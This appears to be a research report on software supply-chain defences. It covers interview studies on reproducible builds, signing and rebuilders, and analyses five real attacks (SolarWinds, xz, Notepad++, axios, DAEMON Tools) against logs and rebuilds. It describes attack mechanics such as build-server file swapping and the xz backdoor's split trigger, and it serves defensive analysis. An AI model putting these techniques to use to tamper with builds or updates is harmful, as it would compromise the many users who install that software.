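Logs and reproducible builds expose an attack only if somebody reads the entries, rebuilds the releases and follows up anything suspicious. Researchers interviewed about 60 developers and managers, in four sets of interviews, about why they do or don't do this work. The samples are small and most of the interviewees already cared about the subject, so the interviews are better evidence of people's reasons than of how common those reasons are.

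### What motivates the enthusiasts

Fourné, Wermke and colleagues (2023), in *It's like flossing your teeth*, interviewed 24 developers between August and November 2022. They emailed 100 members of the Reproducible Builds mailing list, followed up recommendations, and recruited four people at the project's summit in Venice. They expected developers outside this community to be unfamiliar with reproducible builds, and acknowledge that their sample favours enthusiasts. Five of the 24 had cut back on the work or never fully started it.

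Eighteen interviewees said their main motive was better software. Ten mentioned slow builds, which reproducibility can speed up because a machine can reuse stored results for anything that hasn't changed. One company took up reproducible builds after build failures repeatedly stopped about 500 people from working for half a day. Such motives can lead companies that never expect an attack to make their builds reproducible, but a company that only wants faster builds has no reason to help outsiders rebuild its releases.

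Fourteen interviewees saw reproducible builds as protection against coercion. One imagined a kidnapper demanding that they plant malware, and said they could reply that people would notice it. That reply protects the developer only if the kidnapper believes that somebody rebuilds the releases.

Twenty-three of the 24 interviewees could not name a security incident that reproducible builds had prevented or caused. The other had found a serious mistake, though not an attack, by rebuilding a package and comparing it with the published file. The two differed because the published file contained the passphrase for a signing key. The maintainer had typed the passphrase as part of a command, and the build had copied the command into the file.

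### Why others don't build reproducibly

Thirteen of these interviewees also gave reasons against the work. It was repetitive, employers didn't support it, and a package could lose its reproducible status when somebody tested it under a new condition. They also depended on the developers whose programs they packaged. One said that these developers rarely rejected the idea outright, and that "the most common interaction with upstream is silence."

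Companies had trouble seeing what they would gain from reproducible builds. Butler, Gamalielsson and colleagues (2022), in *On business adoption and use of reproducible builds*, interviewed eight people, most of whom had used or considered the method. The team found them through its own contacts and by approaching known advocates. Six authors also described practice at their own companies. Of these companies, only Saab, which must be able to recreate certified flight software exactly, used reproducible builds in production. PrimeKey, a security company, had experimented with the method but found the Java tools immature, and its customers weren't asking for reproducible builds.

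One of the eight said that switching would be "too much of a burden" and that a record of what went into each build was more important. Another argued that reproducible builds inside a company that sells closed software have no tangible effect on its users. That is largely true as long as nobody outside the company can see the source code, because users can't compare the release with a build of their own.

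*S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) reports that some participants at an industry meeting in March 2025 saw no value in getting the same output from two builds and preferred provenance. However, provenance would not have stopped the first two malicious Ultralytics releases, which had accurate attestations from a hijacked build job.

*Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (Méndez Veiga and Hänggi, 2025) favours reproducible builds but says they do nothing for end users by themselves. Users benefit only if independent parties rebuild the software and installers or app stores act on the results. The strongest rejection of the method comes from the maintainer of Rust for the Linux distribution openSUSE, who wrote in a 2024 blog post that reproducible builds have "no impact on the security of a supply chain" and cost a lot. The security claim is too strong, because one honest rebuilder can expose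 tampering on a build server, but it is closer to the truth when nobody rebuilds anything.

### Developers who had not volunteered for the cause

In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) looked for a less committed group. They interviewed 12 developers of software for Intel's SGX, a processor feature that isolates a program and attests to its digest, much like the hardware behind WhatsApp's Private Processing. Without a reproducible build, outsiders can't link that digest to any source code. The team sent 62 invitations, offered a gift card, and said no experience with reproducibility was necessary. People who ignored the invitation may care even less about reproducibility than those who accepted.

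Seven of the 12 interviewees thought "reproducible" meant that other people could repeat published results. Three described it as getting the same program from the same source. After the researchers explained their definition, one interviewee said reproducibility was a priority in their project, and eight said it had little or no priority. One said companies "know this is a problem, but they don't care about this."

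The developer who did prioritize reproducible builds also used them as a selling point. Customers thought they were important until they learned what verification involved, and then they were satisfied with a checkbox. If customers never verify the build, a captured publisher can also claim that it is reproducible.

The cost varied. One team assigned an employee to the problem for five or six weeks, and another estimated that it had taken 5 to 10% of its development budget over the years. Six interviewees reported another obstacle, limited control over the build environment, which could depend on other teams or on outside software.

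The researchers also examined 115 projects that used SGX or similar technology from Intel and AMD. They tried to rebuild only the 27 that supplied both source code and something to compare a rebuild with. Seven matched using public instructions alone, and three more matched after the developers supplied missing details. For one Microsoft framework, the missing detail was the name of the folder Microsoft built it in. Nobody had hidden this deliberately, but an outsider who didn't ask would have found a mismatch and had no way to explain it.

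### Signing without verifying

A similar gap exists between signing software and checking signatures. *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024) reports interviews with 18 practitioners from 13 organisations. The researchers contacted 30 people, starting with members of a conference committee on which one of the researchers served, then through recommendations and industry contacts. Many interviewees contributed to projects on supply-chain security, so ordinary companies probably check less than the interviewees' organisations did.

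All 18 said their organisations signed their final products. Far fewer described checking signatures at earlier stages:

| Software | Interviewees whose teams sign it | Interviewees who reported verifying signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Their own source code | 14 | 4, before building |
| The output of the build | 14 | 2, before deployment |
| Libraries from outside | Not applicable | 3 |

The two who verified build signatures worked for the same organisation. One interviewee said that everybody on the team signed their changes to the source code, but that if somebody stopped, "I don't think much would really happen."

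Interviewees did not verify because open-source libraries often had no signature, and a valid signature from a stranger gave them little reason to trust the code. They relied instead on code review, scanners, internal copies of libraries, or the checks built into package managers such as Go's. Some rebuilt libraries from source. These precautions are sensible, but a scanner may miss new malware, and a company that installs its own build without comparing it with the published one won't find out if the published one is malicious.

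Kalu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked about Sigstore in particular in *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*. Their 17 interviewees closely match those in the signing study, so the two papers appear to draw on the same interviews and should not count as separate samples. Thirteen of the 17 worked for organisations that used Sigstore. Eight used its Rekor log, three of them only in a pilot.

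Three interviewees named the log as an advantage of Sigstore, while six described problems with it. Some worried that a public log would reveal sensitive details about their companies' software, and some needed to work on networks with no internet connection. Only one complained about the effort of monitoring the log, probably because few of them were doing it, though it could also mean that monitoring is easy. A user of Rekor may only record their own signatures there.

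The team then tried to test its findings with a survey of the Sigstore community. After five months of repeated requests, it had 13 responses, seven of them complete enough to analyse. These studies don't provide a reliable estimate of what share of Sigstore's users read the log.

### Who rebuilds the releases

Few outsiders rebuild published software and report the results. Méndez Veiga and Hänggi wrote that "only very few independent verifiers exist", and Malka and Engelen describe current monitoring as largely centralised and specific to each project. The known rebuilders include:

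| Software | Rebuilder | Relationship to the publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Debian | reproduce.debian.net | Run within the Reproducible Builds project, which grew out of Debian |
| Arch Linux | The distribution's own service | Same organisation |
| Nix | A small group of volunteers using Lila | Members of the Nix community |
| F-Droid | Its verification server | Same organisation |
| Go toolchain | Google and Source Spotter | Source Spotter is independent |

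Even a rebuilder within the same organisation can catch an attacker who controls only the build server, but it offers much less protection if the attacker controls the organisation's management or has infiltrated its staff. Debian is better placed than Arch or F-Droid in this respect, but some of the same people work on Debian and on reproduce.debian.net, so an attacker might be able to pressure both at once.

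The rebuilders may also share software. Reproducible Builds (2026) describes reproduce.debian.net as an instance of rebuilderd, the program that Arch Linux also uses. Someone who captured rebuilderd's release channel might be able to make both services report false matches. A second rebuilder for Debian would add more protection if it ran different software.

Outside rebuilders can help a distribution even when there is no attack. One team that set up its own verifier for Arch Linux traced a mismatch to its cause and sent the program's developers a correction. The user who rebuilt grep noticed that an official result no longer held.

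Lila spreads the work more widely. Whenever a volunteer's machine finishes building a package, Lila signs a report of the result and sends it to a central server. Whoever controls the server can't forge a report without the volunteer's key, but could leave out reports of mismatches. The large number of reports is also a poor measure of Lila's independence, because a small group submitted them and each person can submit thousands.

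Some rebuilding is private. One of Butler and colleagues' interviewees worked for a company that makes safety-critical software and rebuilds Debian for itself, package by package. Such a company might notice a tampered package that public rebuilding services had missed. But it rebuilds to protect itself, and other users benefit only if it tells them what it finds.

### Who pays for the work

Volunteers do much of the public work. Fourné and colleagues describe most of the open-source developers involved as hobbyists and list lack of funding among the developers' main complaints. At the time of the interviews, the Reproducible Builds project paid one developer to write its monthly reports. Lila depends on trusted participants to donate computer time, though Malka and Engelen say several have offered.

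Computing may be the cheaper part of checking builds, judging by Nikitin and colleagues' low estimate of what it costs to rebuild Debian's security updates. Investigating mismatches takes skilled people, and the interviewees who did this work described it as tedious.

Butler and colleagues report that Chris Lamb of the Reproducible Builds project wants rebuilders in different places, under different legal systems and with different computers, so that it would be harder for one government or one software flaw to compromise them all. Butler and colleagues could only speculate about what would motivate such a varied group. One possibility is a shared need for security, which has worked for the Tor Browser, where several people build each release independently and compare the results. Most software has no similar community of people who fear the same attackers.

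### Letting the installer ask the rebuilders

Repro-threshold lets APT, Debian's package installer, require agreement from several rebuilders before it installs a package. Suppose a user trusts three rebuilders and requires two to agree. If an attacker has tampered with a package on Debian's build server, APT will refuse it unless two of the three confirm the tampered file. The attacker therefore has to capture two rebuilders as well as Debian. The user is protected without having to read reports or investigate the mismatch.

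With a strict threshold, the rule would block updates to any package that rebuilders can't reproduce, such as the 60 on Levsen's example machine. Users could make exceptions, but an attacker could exploit them. The rule would also delay urgent security fixes until enough rebuilders had finished building them. And "two of three" offers little protection unless Debian has three rebuilders that an attacker can't capture together.

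The developer kpcyrd, who also publishes rebuilderd, announced version 0.1.0 of repro-threshold on rb-general, the Reproducible Builds mailing list, around the end of 2025. A distribution is unlikely to have made such an early version its default, and it is unclear whether any has made the tool a default since. Until one does, the tool protects only users who have heard of it and chosen their own rebuilders.

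In 2025, Méndez Veiga and Hänggi knew of no package manager or app store that used reproducibility results. They overlooked F-Droid's requirement that builds match, and Debian has since added a reproducibility rule for new packages. Both apply before publication, so they would not stop a captured archive from sending a different file to one user, but a check on the user's own machine could.

### Making each check cheaper

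Automation could replace some of the missing people. Solarin and colleagues already used AI agents to investigate mismatches, but reviewing every new release for malicious code is harder. Before relying on an AI reviewer, a distribution would need to know how often the reviewer misses backdoors and raises false alarms. The rebuilding experiments included no planted backdoors and provide neither rate.

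Another approach would let users check a build without repeating it. Reproducible Builds summarises a 2026 proposal by Ron and Monperrus to run the compiler inside a special virtual machine that produces a cryptographic proof along with the program. The proof shows that a particular compiler turned particular source code into exactly that file. A user's machine could verify the proof without finding independent rebuilders, but somebody would still have to read the source code and decide whether to trust the compiler.

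## Past attacks and what the checks would have shown

Since 2020, attackers have captured release channels through a build server, a maintainer's position, a download server and a publishing account. None of the channels in the five attacks below refused software that was missing from a transparency log or that outsiders had failed to rebuild. What these checks would have done is therefore an inference from how each attack worked. The inferences assume that users' machines enforce the log, that rebuilders have clean tools, and that the attackers would not have changed their plans.

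### SolarWinds: code added during the build

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and governments use to monitor their networks. Between March and June 2020, it released Orion updates containing a backdoor called SUNBURST. SolarWinds later found that the attackers had captured the system that built Orion, without changing its source repository.

CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the program that the attackers ran on the build server:

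1. Every second, it looked for running copies of MsBuild, which directs compilation, and checked whether they were building Orion.
2. If one was, it replaced a single source file, `InventoryManager.cs`, with a backdoored version before the compiler read it.
3. When the build ended, it put the original file back.

The attackers took great care to avoid build errors, which would have made SolarWinds' developers investigate. Their program replaced the source file only if its digest matched the expected value, and it suppressed compiler warnings about the added code. SolarWinds then signed the updates and posted them on its website as usual.

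Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the affected versions, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers went on to hack fewer than 100 of them. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) explains how the attackers could choose their targets after sending everyone the same update. The backdoor waited about two weeks and then sent them a request that contained the victim's network name in code. They could reply with further instructions or switch the backdoor off permanently.

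FireEye, a security company, was one of those few. In *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, Mandia (2021) told Congress how his staff found the backdoor. In late November 2020 they followed up an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone for login codes, and learned that the employee had not registered it. More than 100 people worked on the investigation, which eventually led to an Orion server. According to The Record, the investigators examined 4,000 program files and converted millions of lines of machine code back into readable form before they found the backdoor.

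FireEye told SolarWinds about SUNBURST on December 12, almost nine months after SolarWinds signed the file that FireEye analysed. Two customers had reported suspicious activity earlier, according to SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*. Two outside security companies helped investigate the first report, but nobody found the cause.

Requiring SolarWinds to log its updates would probably not have revealed the backdoor, because the company would have logged the backdoored updates itself, each as an ordinary entry.

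A rebuild would very likely have exposed the attack. Anyone who compiled Orion from the repository on a clean machine would have got a component that differed from the backdoored one in the release. Investigators would also have known from the mismatch which file to examine, while FireEye had to search thousands. The warning might even have come before the first backdoored update. In October 2019, about five months earlier, the attackers tested their method by inserting code into an Orion release, and a rebuild should have failed to match that release.

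Because Orion's source code is secret, only SolarWinds or auditors it chose could have done this. They would have needed a reproducible build and a machine that the attackers did not control. A second machine inside the company might not have been safe, since the attackers had been in its systems for at least nine months before the October test. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments with different credentials and compares the results. An attacker would have to tamper with all three, but customers still rely on the company to compare the builds and act on any difference.

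### xz: a trigger in the archive and a payload in the repository

The xz project makes liblzma, a compression library that many Linux programs use. On some distributions these include sshd, the server program for remote logins. Someone who had become a trusted maintainer put a backdoor for sshd into two versions of xz. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates version 5.6.0 to late February 2024 and version 5.6.1 to March 9.

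Freund (2024) disclosed the attack on March 29, about five weeks after the first malicious release, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. Freund, who wrote that he was not a security researcher, had noticed that remote logins on Debian's unstable branch were using a lot of processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. A tool that checks programs for memory errors had also produced odd warnings. He first suspected Debian's package, then traced the problem to xz itself.

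Nobody has a count of the affected machines. Freund wrote that few distributions had adopted the new versions, and those mostly in pre-release software. Linux Compatible lists notices from Debian's testing branch, Fedora 40 and Rawhide, Arch, Kali and Gentoo.

The attacker had split the backdoor between the project's public repository and its release archive, the packaged copy of the source that distributions download. Most of the backdoor, the payload, was in the repository, disguised as two compressed test files. The payload did nothing without a trigger, which was a line in a build script. That line appeared only in the release archive, so a reviewer who read the repository would not have seen it.

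When a distribution built xz from the archive, the attack worked like this:

1. The extra line ran a script hidden in one of the test files.
2. The script checked that it was on 64-bit PC Linux, that the build used the GCC compiler and the GNU linker, and that it was making a Debian or RPM package.
3. If all of this was true, it extracted machine code from the other test file and added it to liblzma.

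A rebuilder checking Debian's package would have installed the compiler listed in the `.buildinfo` file and started from Debian's source package, which contained the malicious archive. The trigger would have run again with all its conditions met, because the rebuilder was also making a Debian package with the same tools. The script would have added the same machine code, and the result would have matched the published file. The match would have correctly shown that Debian's package came from that source.

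A library rebuilt from the repository would not have matched Debian's, because the repository lacked the trigger and the payload would have stayed in the test files. But an investigator could easily have dismissed the difference. Release archives often differ from the repository for innocent reasons, since they contain build files that a project has generated or copied from elsewhere. The trigger was an extra line in one of these files, `build-to-host.m4`, which came from another project and was not used in xz's repository. To find the line, somebody would have had to compare the file with the original.

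A project could make this comparison much easier by letting anyone reproduce the release archive from a stated commit, and distributions could build directly from the repository. Either practice would have exposed the trigger this attacker used, but a maintainer could have put the line in the repository instead. Every rebuild would then have matched, although reviewers would have had a better chance of seeing the line.

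A log would have contained ordinary entries for both versions. If each entry had named the commit as well as the archive, monitors could have tested whether the commit produced the archive. Somebody would still have needed to read the build scripts and ask what the test files were for. According to Freund, no test in version 5.6.0 used them.

### Notepad++: updates for selected users

The attack on Notepad++, a text editor for Windows, is the only one of the five in which the attackers sent the malicious file to selected users alone. They captured the project's delivery route. When the updater looked for a new version, it asked the project's website for a download address. CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026) reproduces the developer's statement that the attackers redirected certain users' requests and answered with their own download address. Security researchers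 believed a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.

AISLE's *The Notepad++ Supply Chain Breach* explains how a captured server can recognise requests from an organisation's range of internet addresses and reply with a malicious link, while sending everyone else the normal one.

The attackers got in through the company that hosted the website. Hostinger reports that the attackers had access to the server until September 2, 2025, and apparently lost it when the company did scheduled maintenance. They kept the credentials for an internal service until December 2 and could have used them to keep redirecting requests. The developer estimates that the attack lasted from June to December 2.

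The number of victims is unknown. After the disclosure, Kaspersky searched its own data and found about a dozen machines that had been targeted between July and October (*The Notepad++ supply chain attack*, 2026). They belonged to individuals in Vietnam, El Salvador and Australia, a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador and an IT provider in Vietnam. These figures cover only machines that ran Kaspersky's products, which blocked the attacks the company identified.

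With so few targets, few people had a malicious file to examine. Kaspersky saw the first one in late July, but nobody submitted its download address to VirusTotal, a public scanning service, until late September. A user on the Notepad++ forum described what the malicious updates did. Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates* reports that in early December the researcher Kevin Beaumont said he knew of three organisations whose break-ins had started with Notepad++. Hostinger had found suspicious activity on its server on December 1.

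An updater that required a log entry signed by the developer would probably have blocked the attack, since nothing suggests that the attackers had the developer's signing key. A sound signature check would have blocked it too. The project signed its downloads, but Privacy Guides' *Notepad++ Subject to Supply Chain Attack for Months* (2026) quotes Beaumont as saying that some earlier versions relied on a self-signed certificate. The updater also did not properly verify what it downloaded. Version 8.8.9, released on December 9, began checking the installer's certificate and signature.

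A log would have added more protection if the attackers had also stolen the signing key. Kaspersky describes seven malicious installers, each with its own digest, so the attackers would have had to make seven public entries to reach about a dozen known targets. The developer could have found these entries by comparing the log with the project's list of releases.

The public release was genuine, but the victims had a different file, so rebuilding the release would not have exposed the attack. Victims could have discovered the difference by comparing their file's digest with the published one, without rebuilding anything, but they would first have needed a reason to check. The channel lacked an updater that made this comparison every time.

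### axios: a stolen publishing account

Axios, the JavaScript library that also endangered OpenAI's signing certificate, has more than 100 million downloads a week. In March 2026 attackers tricked its lead maintainer into giving them control of his computer. His account, which Solar Designer (2026) quoted on the oss-security mailing list, describes a fake company with its own Slack workspace and a video meeting that several people seemed to attend. During the meeting, he saw a message that something on his system was out of date. He installed the supposed update, which gave the attackers remote access.

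The attackers used the maintainer's npm credentials to publish Axios 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC on March 31 and 0.30.4 at about 01:00. npm removed both at 03:15, so 1.14.1 was available for just under three hours. SecureLayer7's *Axios NPM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) puts the first confirmed infection 89 seconds after publication.

The total number of infections is unknown. People and automated jobs usually download axios about 1.8 million times in three hours, but that figure includes older versions and repeated downloads. Bugs in the malware limited the damage. In *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*, Tafani-Dereeper (2026) found that the Windows program never started its main routine and that the Linux program crashed in many automated environments after sending the attackers a list of files.

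The first outside detections came at about 01:00, some 40 minutes after publication. *Behind the Scenes* (Sharma, 2026) describes how StepSecurity, the security company Sharma works for, noticed the attack. Its automated scanner rejected version 1.14.1 on six grounds, including a new dependency that the code never used and a missing provenance attestation. Another of its tools detected build machines contacting an unfamiliar server. When the company posted a warning on the project's GitHub page, the attackers deleted it through the maintainer's account. This happened about 20 times before GitHub suspended the account. A second maintainer lacked the permissions to remove the attackers and had to ask npm for help.

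The effect of a required log would have depended on who could add entries. If npm had logged every upload automatically, as Go's checksum database logs every module, both versions would have had valid entries and installed normally. At the time, the entries would have added little to npm's public list of versions, but they would have helped investigators later, because npm deleted most of its public record of version 1.14.1 along with the package.

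A stricter installer could have required an entry from the project's usual release job, which had published version 1.14.0. It would have refused 1.14.1, because the attackers uploaded that version directly. The older 0.x branch is harder to protect this way because, as Tafani-Dereeper reports, it still relied on a long-lived token. A strict rule would have stopped the malicious 0.30.4, but probably also the project's legitimate 0.x releases. VentureBeat (2026) points out that npm's recent reforms had strengthened the systems around the maintainer's account but left the account itself as a single point of failure.

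A rebuild would probably have failed to match the published package, provided the rebuilder compared the whole package, including its metadata. The library's source code was identical in versions 1.14.0 and 1.14.1. The attackers had added one line to `package.json`, the metadata file that lists what else npm should install. The line added `plain-crypto-js`, their own package, which ran the malware when installed.

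The attackers controlled the maintainer's GitHub account, so they could also have made the rebuild match by adding the same line to the public source before publishing. They might then have used the normal release job and obtained a valid attestation, as the TanStack attackers did six weeks later. The malicious line would have been visible in the repository, but no automatic check would have failed.

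Either check would have needed to finish before installation, since a rebuilder cannot work fast enough to prevent an infection 89 seconds after release. Delaying installation by one day would have been enough in this case. Defenders also needed somewhere to publish warnings that the captured account could not delete.

### DAEMON Tools: malware in the official installers

DAEMON Tools lets Windows users open disk images as if they were physical discs. GCVE's *CVE-2026-8398* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, records that the official website distributed malicious installers of the Lite edition from about April 8 to May 5, 2026. The attackers had altered three of the programs inside, and all three carried valid signatures from the developer, AVB Disc Soft.

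According to the same entry, the attackers had controlled the company's "build or distribution infrastructure", but the entry does not specify which. Because the files carried the company's signatures, the attackers must have changed them before the company signed them, or gained some way to use its key. They could not simply have swapped the files on the web server. Kaspersky told The Hacker News (2026) that the Mac version was unaffected.

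The Daemon Tools installers delivered malware to thousands of PCs in more than 100 countries, TechSpot reports. The attackers seem to have wanted only information from most of these machines. Help Net Security's *Attackers compromised Daemon Tools software to deliver backdoors* (2026) describes a first program that collected details such as language settings and installed software. The attackers then sent more sophisticated malware to only some of the machines, according to www1.ru's *Backdoor in DAEMON Tools* (2026). Like the SolarWinds attackers, they infected many machines and then chose which ones to attack further.

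Kaspersky discovered the attack while studying data from machines that run its products (SME Channels, *Kaspersky Uncovers Sophisticated Global Supply Chain Attack Hidden Inside Trusted Daemon Tools*, 2026). The attack had gone on for about four weeks. AVB Disc Soft released a clean version within 12 hours of learning of the problem (Neowin, 2026), and Kaspersky (2026) confirmed that the malicious behaviour was gone.

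The likely effect of a log depends on how the attackers produced the malicious installers, which is uncertain. If they had captured the build server, the company would have logged the installers as its own, and the entries would have looked normal. If they had used the signing key without the company's knowledge, they would have had to add entries themselves. The company could then have compared those entries with its own builds and found files it had never made.

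In both cases, a rebuild from clean source should have differed from the three altered programs. DAEMON Tools is closed-source, so this check would again have depended on the company or its auditors. A rebuild would have matched if the attackers had also changed the source code, though nothing in the published accounts suggests that they did.

Enforcement would have been another problem. Some victims must have been installing DAEMON Tools for the first time, so they had no updater to look for a log entry. Windows, or the browser that downloaded the installer, would have had to check instead.

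### The checks compared

The answers about logs and rebuilds in this table are inferences:

| Attack | Captured part | Log alone | Rebuild alone | Both | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Build server | Ordinary entries | Mismatch, but only for the company or its auditors | A mismatch that customers can tie to the file they installed | Access to the source, and an independent build machine |
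| xz | Maintainer | Ordinary entries | Match from the archive, mismatch from the repository | Proof that archive and commit differ, if the entry names both | Somebody to read build scripts and test files |
| Notepad++ | Delivery server | Updater refuses the file | Match on the public release | Updater refuses the file | An updater that enforces the check |
| axios | Publishing account | Valid entries, unless installers require the usual release job | Mismatch if the comparison includes metadata | A lasting record of a release that does not match its source | A wait before installation, and protection for the source repository |
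| DAEMON Tools | Build or distribution system | Ordinary or unexplained entries, depending on the route | Mismatch, but only for the company or its auditors | A mismatch that customers can tie to the installer | Access to the source, and a check at first installation |

A required log would have had its clearest effect on the Notepad++ attack, but a proper signature check would have been enough there. Rebuilding would have helped more often, because in three of the other attacks the published file did not come from the publisher's genuine source. In the two closed-source cases, a log would have let customers' machines confirm, before installing a file, that it was the one the auditors had rebuilt. Transparency logs are best suited to exposing attacks that deliver a file with the publisher's valid signature to selected users only. None of the five attackers did this, and the BoltDB lookalike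 and the Ultralytics releases were also available to everyone.

### How people found the attacks

No log monitor or rebuilder discovered any of these attacks. StepSecurity's scanner came closest, with the missing attestation as one of six warning signs. The malicious code was already running when FireEye noticed an unfamiliar phone, Freund noticed slow logins, and several organisations traced break-ins to Notepad++.

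The attack on axios went undetected for about 40 minutes, those on DAEMON Tools and xz for four to five weeks, the one on Notepad++ for more than four months, and the one on SolarWinds for almost nine months. Axios was unusual because companies automatically scan new npm packages, and the suspicious dependency was in a short, readable file. The attackers who stayed hidden longest used their access against few victims, though five cases are too few to establish a rule.

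If an auditor had needed a whole day to rebuild and compare each release, the alarm would still have come about four weeks earlier for DAEMON Tools and more than eight months earlier for SolarWinds, but almost a day too late for axios.

The estimates assume that someone would have taken a mismatch seriously. SolarWinds received two customer reports and did not trace them to the backdoor, so it might have disregarded a mismatch too.

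### Attacks missing from the record

Assuming that the attackers would have behaved the same way with the checks in place probably makes the checks look more effective than they would have been. The SolarWinds attackers studied the build process before they wrote a tool for it. If the company had compared builds from several machines, they would presumably have looked for a way into all of them, or tried to change the source. The Notepad++ attackers chose a target whose updater had weak checks, and might have picked another program if its updater had been stronger.

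The known cases also exclude attacks that nobody found. The SolarWinds attackers removed their code from the build system in June 2020, six months before anyone told the company about it. FireEye's first clue, a newly registered phone, was easy to overlook because employees often register new phones when a popular model comes out. A person with no security team, targeted by a single malicious update, would be much less likely to find it and produce a report that others could study.

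These cases also cannot show how often exposure deters an attack. An attacker who considers a logged release channel and gives up leaves no malicious file and no victim. A long period without known attacks, like the clean record of Go's log, would not show that logging had deterred anyone. Evidence of deterrence would have to come from the attackers themselves, such as captured planning documents or testimony that they abandoned an attack because of a log.
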